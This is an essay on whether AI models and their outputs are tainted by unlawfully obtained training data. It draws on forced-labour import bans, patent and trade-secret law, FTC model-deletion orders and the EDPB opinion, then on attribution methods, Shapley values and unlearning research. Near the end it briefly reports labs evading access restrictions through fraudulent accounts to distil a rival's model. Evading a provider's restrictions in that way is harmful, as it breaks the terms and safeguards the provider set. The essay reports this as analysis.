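Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 bars the import of goods that forced labourers abroad mined, produced or manufactured "wholly or in part". Forced labour means involuntary work done under threat of a penalty. The section sets no minimum share, so a little forced-labour cotton is enough to bar a shirt. Customs officers can detain a shipment on evidence that falls well short of proof. The importer can then try to show that nobody was forced to make the goods, or can ship them to another country. Allowing re-export makes little sense if the goods themselves are the problem.

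The ban served partly to protect American producers. It exempted goods that they could not supply in sufficient quantity, an exception Congress removed in 2016.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, makes the ban much easier to apply to goods from Xinjiang, a region of western China. Customs officers presume that forced labour was involved in anything made even partly there, and in goods from listed companies elsewhere. An importer must either rebut the presumption with "clear and convincing" evidence or show that the goods have no connection with the region or the listed companies. For a shirt, that can mean tracing the cotton back through the spinner to the farm. Mukherjee and Chang's proposal for AI models is milder, because the developer must prove a clean history only after a court has found that the original model infringed.

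The European Union's Regulation 2024/3015, which bans goods made with forced labour, will apply from December 2027. It covers goods made inside the EU as well as imports. Authorities will be able to order a company to withdraw and dispose of goods, but only if they establish that forced labour was used. The regulation does not apply to goods that have already reached their end users.

When EU negotiators agreed on the law in March 2024, the Council of the EU explained how it would treat products made partly with forced labour. A carmaker would have to dispose of a replaceable part made by forced labourers but could keep the rest of the car. If forced labourers picked the tomatoes in a sauce, the manufacturer would have to dispose of all the sauce. Model weights are much more like the sauce, because training on each work adjusts the same set of numbers.

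The model trained on a thousand stolen works fails the "wholly or in part" test, however small their share of the training data. It is less clear that its outputs fail. Customs officers ask who picked the cotton in a shirt but don't usually ask who built the loom. A model is more like the loom than the cotton, because it isn't used up in producing an answer.

Every new shirt also needs more cotton, so each sale pays someone to keep forcing people to pick it. A model, by contrast, can answer a billion questions without its developer stealing another book. Buying its answers still rewards the earlier theft and may encourage the next one, but it is less closely tied to further wrongdoing than buying a shirt is.

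The American ban can also end when the abuse does, which fits the conditional view better than the idea that past wrongdoing taints a product permanently. In 2020 US customs began to detain rubber gloves from Top Glove, a Malaysian manufacturer. It let them in again in 2021, after the company dealt with the signs of forced labour and paid its workers more than $30 million. A developer that compensated authors and began buying licences could make a similar case for its later models.

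### Products of a patented process

Patent law has a more selective test. The holder of a US patent on a manufacturing process can stop others from using it in the United States, but until Congress changed the law in 1988, a rival could run the process abroad and ship the products in. Under 35 U.S.C. 271(g), importing, selling or using a product made by a patented process now infringes the patent, even if the manufacturer used the process abroad.

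Under the section, a product no longer counts as made by the process once later processes have "materially changed" it or it has become "a trivial and nonessential component" of something else. In *Eli Lilly v. American Cyanamid* (1996), the patented process made an intermediate chemical that took four more steps to turn into an antibiotic. Lilly argued that the imported antibiotic destroyed the value of its patent. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, looked instead at how much the intermediate and the antibiotic differed in structure and properties, and thought the change was probably material.

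A Senate report on the 1988 law suggested also asking whether it would have been possible, or commercially viable, to make the final product without the patented process. If not, later changes would not protect the importer from liability. This tests counterfactual dependence, meaning how different the result would have been without the wrong. Section 307 has no similar test.

If an AI law copied these limits, the near copy of a stolen picture would fail because it has hardly changed. The new picture in the same style would probably pass as materially changed. The medical answer would pass easily if none of the stolen works was about medicine. It might fail if they included the only good textbook on a rare disease, because a work can be a tiny share of the data and still be essential to one answer. Under the patent statute, retail sellers and noncommercial users are also generally not liable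 when the patent owner has an adequate remedy against someone else, so a patient would be unlikely to be liable under a similar AI law.

Section 271(g) does not cover information. Housey Pharmaceuticals owned patents on a way of testing whether a substance switches a particular protein on or off. It accused Bayer of using the tests to find promising drugs and of bringing what it had learned into the United States. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that the section covers only manufactured physical goods. It also held that a drug identified by the tests was not "made by" them. The judges worried that, on Housey's reading, a person who knew the results might infringe just by entering the country.

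A medical answer is also information, so under *Housey* it would not be a product of the process that generated it. A drug that a chemist found with a model trained on stolen papers would not be one either, provided the model played no part in manufacturing it. The decision interprets the word "made" in one statute and is not an ethical argument, but the worry about the traveller also applies to AI. People pass facts on to one another, so a rule that restricted facts because of their origin would eventually affect people who had never heard of the model.

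Files are harder to classify. In *CNET v. Etilize* (2007), a federal trial judge in California held that an electronic product catalogue could count as a product under the section even though it consists of data. A model's weights, and perhaps a generated picture, look more like that catalogue than like Bayer's test results.

### Railway wheels made with stolen secrets

*TianRui v. ITC* (2011) better fits the puzzle of the two identical pictures. Amsted Industries, an American company, owned a secret process for casting steel railway wheels and had licensed it to a foundry in China. TianRui, another Chinese manufacturer, tried and failed to agree on a licence, then hired nine of the foundry's employees, who brought the secrets with them. The International Trade Commission (ITC), a US agency that can block imports involving unfair competition, barred TianRui's wheels for ten years. The Federal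 Circuit upheld the order. One judge dissented because the theft had taken place in China.

Nobody could learn the secret by looking at a wheel, and nobody suggested that the wheels were unsafe. If two identical wheels arrived at the same port, officers would admit the one from the licensed foundry and turn the other away. By analogy, a model built with a rival's stolen training methods could be excluded even if its weights didn't reveal those methods.

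But besides the theft, the ITC had to find that the imports threatened an American industry, which it did because TianRui's wheels competed with Amsted's. The ban also lasted only ten years, although a wheel cast in the eleventh year would owe just as much to the stolen process. A time limit suits the aim of taking away a head start much better than the aim of keeping out goods made that way.

The rule would also not cover most AI outputs. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the same court held that the ITC's power covers physical articles but not digital files sent over the internet. The ITC might block the import of a server containing a model's weights, but it could not block an answer sent from a data centre abroad.

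### What the FTC has made companies destroy

The words "in whole or in part" also appear in orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that require companies to delete AI models. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces these orders to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The FTC accused it of harvesting data from Facebook users while falsely telling them it collected no identifying information. The agency ordered the company to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from it.

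| Company and year of order | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy, besides data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Face recognition models developed with the photos |
| WW and its app Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app in breach of a children's privacy law | Models developed with that data |
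| Ring, 2023 | Mishandled customers' video recordings | Models developed by reviewing and labelling the recordings, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Broke the same children's privacy law on an education platform | Models developed with the data |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used a face recognition system that mistook shoppers for criminals | Models derived from customers' photos and videos |
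| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data after promising to block tracking | Models and software based on the data |

The agency had previously let companies keep their models. In 2019 it fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube, and Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that the fine would not undo what Google's algorithm had gained from the data. He was happier with the Everalbum order, which made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. But the FTC did not always use this remedy when it could have. When it accused Amazon in 2023 of keeping children's voice recordings to train Alexa, it restricted the future use of deleted recordings and let Amazon keep its existing models.

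Wilf-Townsend found no statute, regulation or court ruling that specifies when deletion is appropriate. The FTC's privacy cases nearly always end in settlements, so judges have had little chance to rule on the question.

The FTC has become more reluctant to issue such orders since 2025. It issued orders covering models against two data brokers, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, in January 2025, a week before President Trump returned to office. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders and to change or drop any that unduly burden AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency first did so in December, when it cancelled an order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. That order didn't require deleting a model, but the review also covers orders that do.

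On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid, a dating site that had violated its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its owner from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but does not require anyone to delete photos or models. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion the same day as one of "the more extreme measures", though he said that no option had been ruled out.

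A 2026 settlement with Kochava, a broker of location data, also seems to be part of this shift. Three former federal officials point out in Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* that the settlement stops the company from selling or sharing sensitive location data without consent, but not from using the data itself. A 2024 order against another broker banned both. Kochava could therefore still draw conclusions about people from where they have been, which is much of what a model trained on such data would do.

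### A model worth $100 million

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's formula a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawful file in the training data is enough to require deleting the whole model. He thinks the early orders were reasonable. Cambridge Analytica's tools seem to have got most of their value from the Facebook data, so destroying them took away roughly what the company had gained. But he objects that the same rule could require destroying a large language model over a single 500-word blog post.

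He imagines that training GPT-4 on Shakespeare's complete works had been unlawful. The works come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. That is about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. Without them, GPT-4 would probably quote *Hamlet* less well, but it would write software just as well.

Take a model worth $100 million in which 0.1% of the training data was wrongful. Suppose that the developer could rebuild it without that data for $30 million, including the sales it would lose in the meantime. It would face very different losses under three possible remedies:

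| Remedy | What the developer loses | What happens to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full deletion | $30 million if it rebuilds, or $100 million if it can't | The developer destroys it |
| Payment of the gain | $100,000, if value is proportional to the share of data | The developer keeps it |
| Fine | Whatever sum the law sets, say $1 million | The developer keeps it |

The middle figure is only a starting point. Losing the wrongful data might cut the model's value by $5 million if it included the best material on a valuable subject, or by nothing if it duplicated licensed material. Measuring this loss is difficult, but Wilf-Townsend thinks a judge often needs only a rough idea. For example, a judge can see that one John Irving novel accounts for little of GPT-4's value without knowing that value exactly.

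The name "algorithmic disgorgement" suggests the second remedy. In ordinary disgorgement, a wrongdoer gives up the net profit attributable to the wrong, and the claimant must present evidence supporting at least a reasonable estimate of that profit. A deletion order requires no such estimate, and in the example it costs the developer at least 300 times what the developer gained.

Defenders of deletion reply that paying back the gain is too small a penalty. A developer that keeps $100,000 if the theft goes unnoticed, and only has to return it if caught, has no financial reason to obey the law. To remove the financial incentive to steal, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must be at least as large as the gain. If regulators catch one such developer in ten, the penalty should be at least $1 million.

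That is a good argument for a penalty well above $100,000, but still far below the loss from full deletion. A $30 million loss would be the right size only if regulators caught one such developer in 300, and a $100 million loss only if they caught one in 1,000. More generally, if the developer can't rebuild, deletion is more than deterrence requires whenever the chance of being caught is greater than the wrongful data's share of the model's value. So the argument is strong for Cambridge Analytica, where that share was close to 100%, and weak for a general-purpose model trained on a few stolen files.

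An excessive penalty might not matter for deliberate thieves, who can avoid it by not stealing, but it could discourage careful developers from building useful models at all. A developer that trains on trillions of tokens can't check the origin of every one, and its suppliers may describe their datasets wrongly, so even a careful developer could lose everything. This is a strong reason to treat knowing theft differently from an honest mistake.

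In a private lawsuit, an author who could credibly threaten deletion might also demand far more than their work contributed. If the wrongful 0.1% consists of 1,000 works, each contributed about $100 of value, but an author might demand $1 million to settle because rebuilding would cost the developer $30 million. Wilf-Townsend thinks such bargaining is acceptable when the author's data accounts for most of the model's value. Either way, if the parties settle, the model survives with its history unchanged, and the author has in effect granted a late licence.

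Fines have weaknesses too. They are hard to set at the right level, and a company that has paid one can keep using the model and train new models with its help. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), as Federman explains, the Supreme Court held that the FTC cannot use its main injunction power to make a company pay back its gains. The agency also cannot fine companies for violations like OkCupid's, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). In such cases deletion, though disproportionate, may be the only available remedy that hurts the company much. That looks like a reason for Congress to give the agency better remedies, but until it does, the case for deletion is stronger than the table suggests.

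Wilf-Townsend would have judges reserve deletion for suitable cases, asking first roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be fair. If not, the judge would consider whether the developer knew it was acting unlawfully, how the hardship to each side compares, and whether a narrower remedy would work, such as a filter or a fee for each infringing output. He compares the innocent developer to someone who unknowingly builds a house a few inches over a neighbour's boundary. If demolition would be expensive, judges usually let the house stand and make the builder pay.

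His test also allows deletion when the wrongful data added almost no value. If users can extract a person's medical records from a model and nobody can prevent it, the harm to that person may justify deleting the model, even if it is worth far more than the records. The same reasoning would cover a model that reproduces a photograph of child abuse. In such cases the judge orders deletion because the model is still harming someone, and the developer's profit hardly matters.

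### How a model was made and what it does

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, by the legal scholar Christina Lee (2025), argues that deletion has become two remedies. Data-based deletion responds to a wrong in making the model, such as collecting photographs unlawfully. It rests on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, which Lee also finds in the exclusionary rule. Use-based deletion responds to harm that the model causes in use, and resembles a product recall. A regulator could order it for a model trained entirely on licensed data, just as it could recall a car made from lawfully bought parts.

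A deletion order supports the idea that history matters in itself only if it is based on how the data was acquired, rather than on what the model can do. These two grounds are easy to confuse. The *New York Times* has asked a court to destroy the OpenAI models that contain its articles, under a section of the Copyright Act that lets judges order the destruction of objects "by means of which" someone may reproduce unlawful copies. The request sounds like a complaint about training, but the section's wording is about what a model can do. A model that learned from the newspaper's articles but could never reproduce them would be hard to fit under it.

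The complaint against Rite Aid was about its use of a face recognition system that wrongly flagged customers. But the order required the company to delete models derived from the photos and videos it had collected while running the system, and Lee points out that these models might not include the system that made the mistakes.

Her main criticism is that both kinds of deletion often penalize the wrong company, because different companies collect the data, train the model and build products on it. For example, the dating site OkCupid broke its promise to users, but it might have had no model to destroy under the FTC's standard clause. Clarifai had the models, but the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. In April 2026, after the settlement, Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them,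 according to The Next Web. It had received the photos in 2014 and did not say how long it had used the models.

Deletion orders are less effective once a model's weights have been published. A court could order Meta to delete a Llama model, but Wilf-Townsend notes that the order normally wouldn't bind the many people who have already downloaded it. Meta would lose an asset while the model stayed in use. The order would therefore go some way toward meeting the objection that Meta should not profit from the model, but would do very little to meet the objection that nobody should use it.

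### A deployer who did not do the training

European regulators have dealt more directly with companies that use a model someone else trained. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for almost anything it does with personal data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of the company that the person's own interests do not override. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. It responded to questions from the Irish regulator, including whether a developer's unlawful training makes later use of the model unlawful.

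Much of the Board's answer depends on whether the model is anonymous. It is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone will get personal data about people in the training set, either by extracting it from the weights or by asking the model questions. The regulator has to consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use, and can't rely on the developer's claim that the model is anonymous.

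Suppose a company trains a medical model on private messages between patients and doctors, without a legal basis. The Board distinguishes three scenarios.

In the first case, the model still contains personal data and the company runs it itself. The Board says regulators must decide case by case, considering whether training and later use serve separate purposes and how far the original lack of a legal basis affects the use. If the company relies on a legitimate interest, its earlier breach counts in the balancing, partly because patients would not have expected their data to be used this way.

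In the second, the company supplies that model to a hospital, which had nothing to do with the training. The hospital should check whether the developer broke the law, for instance by asking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. The greater the risk to patients, the more thorough the check should be. The developer's breach doesn't automatically make the hospital's use unlawful, but a hospital that asks no questions may be at fault itself. This standard is stricter than the one applied to the radio host in *Bartnicki*, who was allowed to broadcast an illegally recorded call even though the Court assumed he had reason to know the recording was illegal.

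In the third case, the company makes the model genuinely anonymous before anyone uses it. If running the model then involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, even though the training was unlawful. The hospital still needs a legal basis for handling what its patients type in, but the developer's unlawful training doesn't prevent it from having one.

This is almost the reverse of the FTC's approach. The FTC made Cambridge Analytica destroy its algorithms whether or not anyone could recover a Facebook user's details from them, whereas for the Board, the later use of a model depends largely on whether personal data remains in it. The Board would agree with Utsunomiya and colleagues that a clean-up doesn't excuse the training. Regulators can still fine the company for the training, and can even order it to erase the model where proportionate, but a successful clean-up removes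 the problem for the hospital.

The Board's approach makes sense if data protection law exists to protect the people in the data, since an anonymous model no longer exposes them. But it does less to discourage other developers from taking data wrongfully. A company that expects regulators to catch it only rarely might find it cheaper to take the messages, anonymise the model and pay an occasional fine than to ask the patients for permission.

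## How much an output owes to the wrongful data, and whether it can be removed

Whether a developer can anonymise a model is a technical question. Most claims of taint also depend on a technical premise, that the output came from the wrongful data. In one sense this is trivially true, because training on each file adjusts the same set of numbers, and every output depends on them. But a stolen novel may have adjusted them in ways that make no difference to an answer about blood pressure. The premise is useful only if it includes how different the output would have been without the novel.

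### Comparing two models

Let D be all the training data and S the wrongful part of it. Suppose a developer trains one model on D and another, in the same way, on D without S. Someone then gives both models the same request x and compares how likely each is to produce the output y:

dependence of y on S = log p(y | x, trained on D) − log p(y | x, trained on D without S)

This measures counterfactual dependence. With logarithms to base 10, a result of 1 means the wrongful data made the output ten times as likely, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative number means it made the output less likely. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of log-probability in a proposal for sharing revenue with copyright owners.

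Suppose a model repeats a stolen poem word for word one time in 100, and a model that never saw the poem would produce those words one time in a billion. In base-10 logarithms, the dependence is −2 − (−9) = 7, so the theft made the output ten million times as likely. If a model gives the right dose of a drug with probability 0.90, and would have done so with probability 0.89 without the stolen works, the dependence is only about 0.005.

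A difference that small could easily be noise, because chance in training makes even two models trained on identical data differ slightly. Wang and colleagues therefore average over several training runs. When an output states a fact, it also makes sense to add up the probabilities of every wording that states it, since a stolen textbook might change how a model phrases its advice without changing the advice.

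The result also depends on which model is used for comparison. A developer that had not stolen 1,000 works might have licensed 1,000 others instead. Comparing its model with one trained on those replacements would often show less dependence on the stolen works than comparing it with one trained without either set. The comparison with replacements is also closer to what a court asks when police say they would have found the evidence anyway.

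### Estimating influence without retraining

This comparison requires training a large model a second time. Doing it separately for every work in the running example would mean training about a million more models, so engineers estimate the result instead.

The best-known estimates use influence functions, which researchers adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017. For a training example z and an output y, the formula is:

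influence of z on y = ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on an example, and ∇L describes how that error changes as the weights change. If the weight changes that reduce the error on z also make y more likely, z gets a high score. H, called the Hessian, accounts for the error being much more sensitive to some weight changes than to others. The score estimates how the output would change if z had counted slightly less in training.

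The formula assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights could reduce the error further, but developers usually stop earlier. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual corrections for this make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing an example. The Hessian of a large model is also far too big to compute exactly, so every practical method approximates it.

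Sindlinger and colleagues checked three of these methods by training small language models, removing the sentences that supported particular facts or grammatical patterns, and training again. Where the model had lost the ability, they checked whether the influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. For one grammatical pattern ("there are few cars"), up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences were of the right kind. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. When they asked a model trained on Wikipedia about facts such as Paris being the capital of France, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. They warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

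Attribution gets harder when many documents say the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for its answers. When a single document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. The share found by EK-FAC, a version of influence functions, fell from 70% to 45%.

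This is partly because the standard formula multiplies the signal from each word by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that word. When the model gives a word a probability of 99%, only 1% of the signal is left, so a fact's source becomes harder to trace as the model learns the fact better. Yu and colleagues corrected for this and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. On their invented facts, this raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Their model was fairly small, and it is uncertain how well the correction would work on a commercial one.

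Attribution methods can also disagree about the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that best supports their claim. Both sides in a lawsuit would have a reason to do this. A judge would do better to ask for results from several methods, checked against at least one real retraining on a smaller scale.

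### A thousand similar works

Even a perfect measure of how much an output depends on each work gives strange results when a model learns the same thing from many works. Suppose a model learns a style from 1,000 similar pictures, and any 100 of them would have been enough. If the developer trains it without one of the pictures, it still learns the style, so the output doesn't depend on any single picture. Yet if the developer leaves out all 1,000, the model can't produce the style. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If the 1,000 artists sued separately and each had to show that the output depended on their own picture, they would all lose, but together they could show that it depended on their pictures as a group.

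Something similar happens in real models. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, and it learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested. They then deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of one of these facts, along with many that mentioned only one half, and trained a new model. The new model still got about 60% of the facts right. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses or came from sentences the filter missed, but it seems to have learned many of the facts indirectly.

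The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, gives each work a share even when no single work is necessary. Imagine adding the works to the training data one at a time, in a random order, and recording how much the model improves when each one arrives. A work's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(works before i, plus i) − v(works before i)]

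Here v is the quantity the developer wants to explain, such as the log-probability of an output. In the example, the model acquires the style when the 100th picture is added. Each picture is equally likely to be the 100th, so each gets 1/1,000 of the credit, and the shares add up to the whole.

Now suppose that 900 of the pictures were licensed and 100 stolen. Without the stolen ones, the model paints just as well, so the output doesn't depend on the theft. The stolen pictures still get a combined Shapley share of 10%. That seems a reasonable way to divide a payment, because each licensed picture contributed no more to the style than each stolen one. But it is a poor test of whether the output exists because of the theft.

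A defender of the inheritance view might answer that any share above zero is enough to taint an output. By that standard, one stolen file would taint almost everything the model produces, because almost every work in the training data has some small effect on almost every output.

Shapley shares also depend on the model used as the baseline. Wang and colleagues can start from a model trained on public-domain works and divide only what the copyrighted works add. If the baseline were a model trained on the 900 licensed pictures, it could already produce the style, and the stolen pictures would get no share. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) notes that people still disagree about which performance measure would be fair to use for v.

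Owners can also manipulate the shares. Suppose two publishers each own enough material to teach a model a subject, so each gets half the credit. One of them then divides its collection between two shell companies, each with enough material to teach the subject alone. Each of the three owners now gets a third, so the publisher that split its collection has raised its share from a half to two-thirds without any change in the data. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by calculating a value for each work and adding up the values of the works each owner holds.

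Calculating an exact Shapley value requires a model for every possible combination of owners. Four owners require 16 models, but 1,000 would require about 10³⁰¹, so researchers have to approximate. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), a start-up called Parallel already pays publishers by estimated Shapley value when AI agents use their work. This is probably easier than dividing the credit for training, because an agent consults only a few sources for each answer.

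### Applying both measures to the three outputs

For the model trained on a thousand stolen works, the two measures would probably give results like these:

| Output | Effect of dropping one stolen work | Effect of dropping all 1,000 | Shapley value of the stolen works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Near copy of a stolen picture | Very large, if it is that picture | Very large | High, and nearly all for that picture |
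| (b) New picture in the artist's style | Small | Large, unless licensed works teach the same style | Moderate, spread over the artist's works |
| (c) Correct medical answer | None | None, unless they include the only good source | Close to zero |

The near copy depends heavily on one file, unless the licensed data also contains the work. Not every stolen work can be reproduced this closely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports an extraction rate of about 5% for Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* from one of Meta's Llama models, but less than 1% from Microsoft's Phi-4. For another book, *Drown*, the rate from the same Llama model was less than 0.4%.

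Suppose 40 of the stolen works are by the artist whose style the picture imitates. Dropping one from the training data would do little, but dropping all 40 would probably remove the recognisable style, unless the developer had also licensed other works by the artist or by many imitators. The model could still draw a horse or a shadow, which it learned to do mostly from the licensed pictures.

The medical answer probably depends very little on the theft if none of the stolen works was about medicine. Wang and colleagues tested something similar by training a small language model on different combinations of five collections of text and measuring how much each collection contributed to a medical abstract. The two medical collections contributed most and Wikipedia a little. Including the proceedings of the European Parliament made the abstract less likely. An awkward implication of a strict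 inheritance view is that stolen works can taint an answer even if they made the model less likely to give it.

Shapley percentages can also be misleading for outputs like this one. Wang and colleagues used an image model trained on four painters to produce pictures unrelated to any of them, and the painters' shares came out nearly equal. The percentages have to add up to 100 even when the total contribution is close to nothing, so a painter could get a quarter of the royalty for a picture that owes almost nothing to their work.

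### How much pirated books add

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) is the most-discussed attempt to measure the effect of pirated data on commercial models. It covers 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3, the collection of pirated books in the Pile. Jia and Nagaraj took about 100 short passages from each book, hid a name in each passage, and asked six models to supply it. In a line from *The Lightning Thief*, for example, the missing name is "Grover".

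Simply comparing books in Books3 with books outside it would be unfair, because people may be more likely to pirate famous books, which models also know from other sources. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year as a natural experiment. Books3 contains many books from the 2010s and few from after 2020, so a book's publication year strongly affects its chance of being included.

They found that inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of about 12%, and GPT-4o's by 2.3 points, from about 11%. These are relative gains of 21–23%. The relative gains for Claude, Gemini and a large Llama model were 7–9%, and a small Llama model showed no detectable gain. The effect was larger for obscure books. This is probably overdetermination again, because a model can learn the names in a famous book from reviews and summaries.

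Comparing books by year of publication may not fully isolate the effect of Books3. A book from 2013 has had longer to be quoted online than one from 2022, and controlling for the number of reviews may not fully correct for this. Jia and Nagaraj also had to infer that most of the companies trained on Books3, because they say this is confirmed only for Llama.

Sag's more basic objection, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, is that the test measures memorisation of particular books and shows "almost nothing" about whether a model is good at translating, summarising or reasoning. This seems right, and Jia and Nagaraj also call the test narrow. Their result is evidence that pirated books leave a trace in commercial models, which matters for outputs like the near copy, but it doesn't show that a medical answer would be worse without those books.

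(To get the full text of the books for their test, Jia and Nagaraj scraped more than 16,000 of them from Libgen, a shadow library. A strict inheritance view would therefore count against their findings as well.)

### Models trained on openly licensed text

Another approach is to train a model without any of the contested data and see how good it is. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, all of it in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it. The text came from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. They left out text written by language models, because it isn't settled whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed data.

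They first trained small models that differed only in their training data. The model trained on their collection beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed datasets on every test, and beat the one trained on the Pile on all but two. A model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests.

They then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The first beat models of the same size and amount of training, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on computer code and academic knowledge but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, possibly because the collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

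The results are good evidence that a developer could have matched the small models of 2023 without unlicensed text, but much weaker evidence about the best current models. Kandpal and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, and it did better than theirs on most tests. They had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train their two-trillion-token model, so suitable text was already in short supply. Leading commercial models are now far more capable than any of these, and nobody has shown how much of the gap comes from unlicensed data and how much from more computing power and better methods.

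An open licence also doesn't settle every question about consent. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose one may never have considered AI training, and that people sometimes repost others' work under a false licence. Some owners opt out by asking web crawlers not to collect their work. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect of respecting these opt-outs on a model's performance the "data compliance gap".

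### Taking the data out again

The surest way to remove wrongful data from a model is to train a new one without it. Retraining is expensive, and a developer who doesn't know where its data came from may not know what to leave out.

A developer can make removal easier by dividing the million or so works among 20 smaller models in advance and combining their answers. If all 1,000 stolen works went to one model, the developer has to retrain only that model, which takes roughly a twentieth of the computation. If they were spread evenly, each model learned from about 50 of them and the developer has to retrain all 20. Dividing the works therefore helps most when the developer groups them by source, so that it can easily drop a doubtful one. However, each smaller model learns from much less data and may perform worse.

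Approximate unlearning tries to get the same result by altering a finished model. One common method reverses the training step, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely while trying to preserve the model's other behavior. Other methods leave the weights alone and change only the user's request or the way the model picks words, so they hide the data without removing it.

Recent tests suggest that even methods that change the weights often hide information instead of erasing it. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught a model the birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then tried five ways of making it forget some of them. After one of these, the model usually answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers could still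 recover up to 97% of the postcodes from its internal probabilities.

Other researchers have found similar problems:

- *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the material when someone rephrases the question.
- In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), a standard check reported that a model had forgotten a planted secret, but the researchers could still extract it every time.
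- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models treated with several common methods quickly relearned the material after a little more training on it. A newer method resisted this better but still fell short of retraining.
- On a test using books, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) found that some methods forgot only partly, while others also destroyed the model's knowledge of the books it was supposed to keep.

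These results suggest that the perfect clean-up Utsunomiya and colleagues assume is still far from achievable. They also matter for Mukherjee and Chang's proposal to let a developer rebut the presumption of taint by unlearning the stolen works, because an auditor who only asked the model a few questions could easily approve a model that still contained those works.

An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that unlearning failed because the model can still state a fact. The model may have learned that fact from a licensed source, as the Wikipedia experiment suggests. The fair comparison is with a model trained without the stolen works, which might know the fact too. An invented person's postcode is easier to judge, because nobody can work it out from other text.

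How much removal matters depends on the complaint. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) found that unlearning stopped a model from reproducing stories almost word for word, but left some similarity in style and content. In the running example, unlearning might remove the near copy while leaving much of the artist's style. If the complaint is that a patient's records could leak, it is a serious failure if an expert can recover anything. If the complaint is that the developer profited from stolen novels, erasing every sentence may not be enough, because the model could keep what it learned from the novels about writing dialogue.

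### Capabilities taken from another company's model

A developer can also take a capability from a rival by distillation, training its own model on the rival's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic says that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, but objects to competitors using it to acquire capabilities cheaply. It also warns that the resulting models probably lack safeguards against misuse. This warning concerns content harm, and would apply equally to an unsafe model that a company had built by itself.

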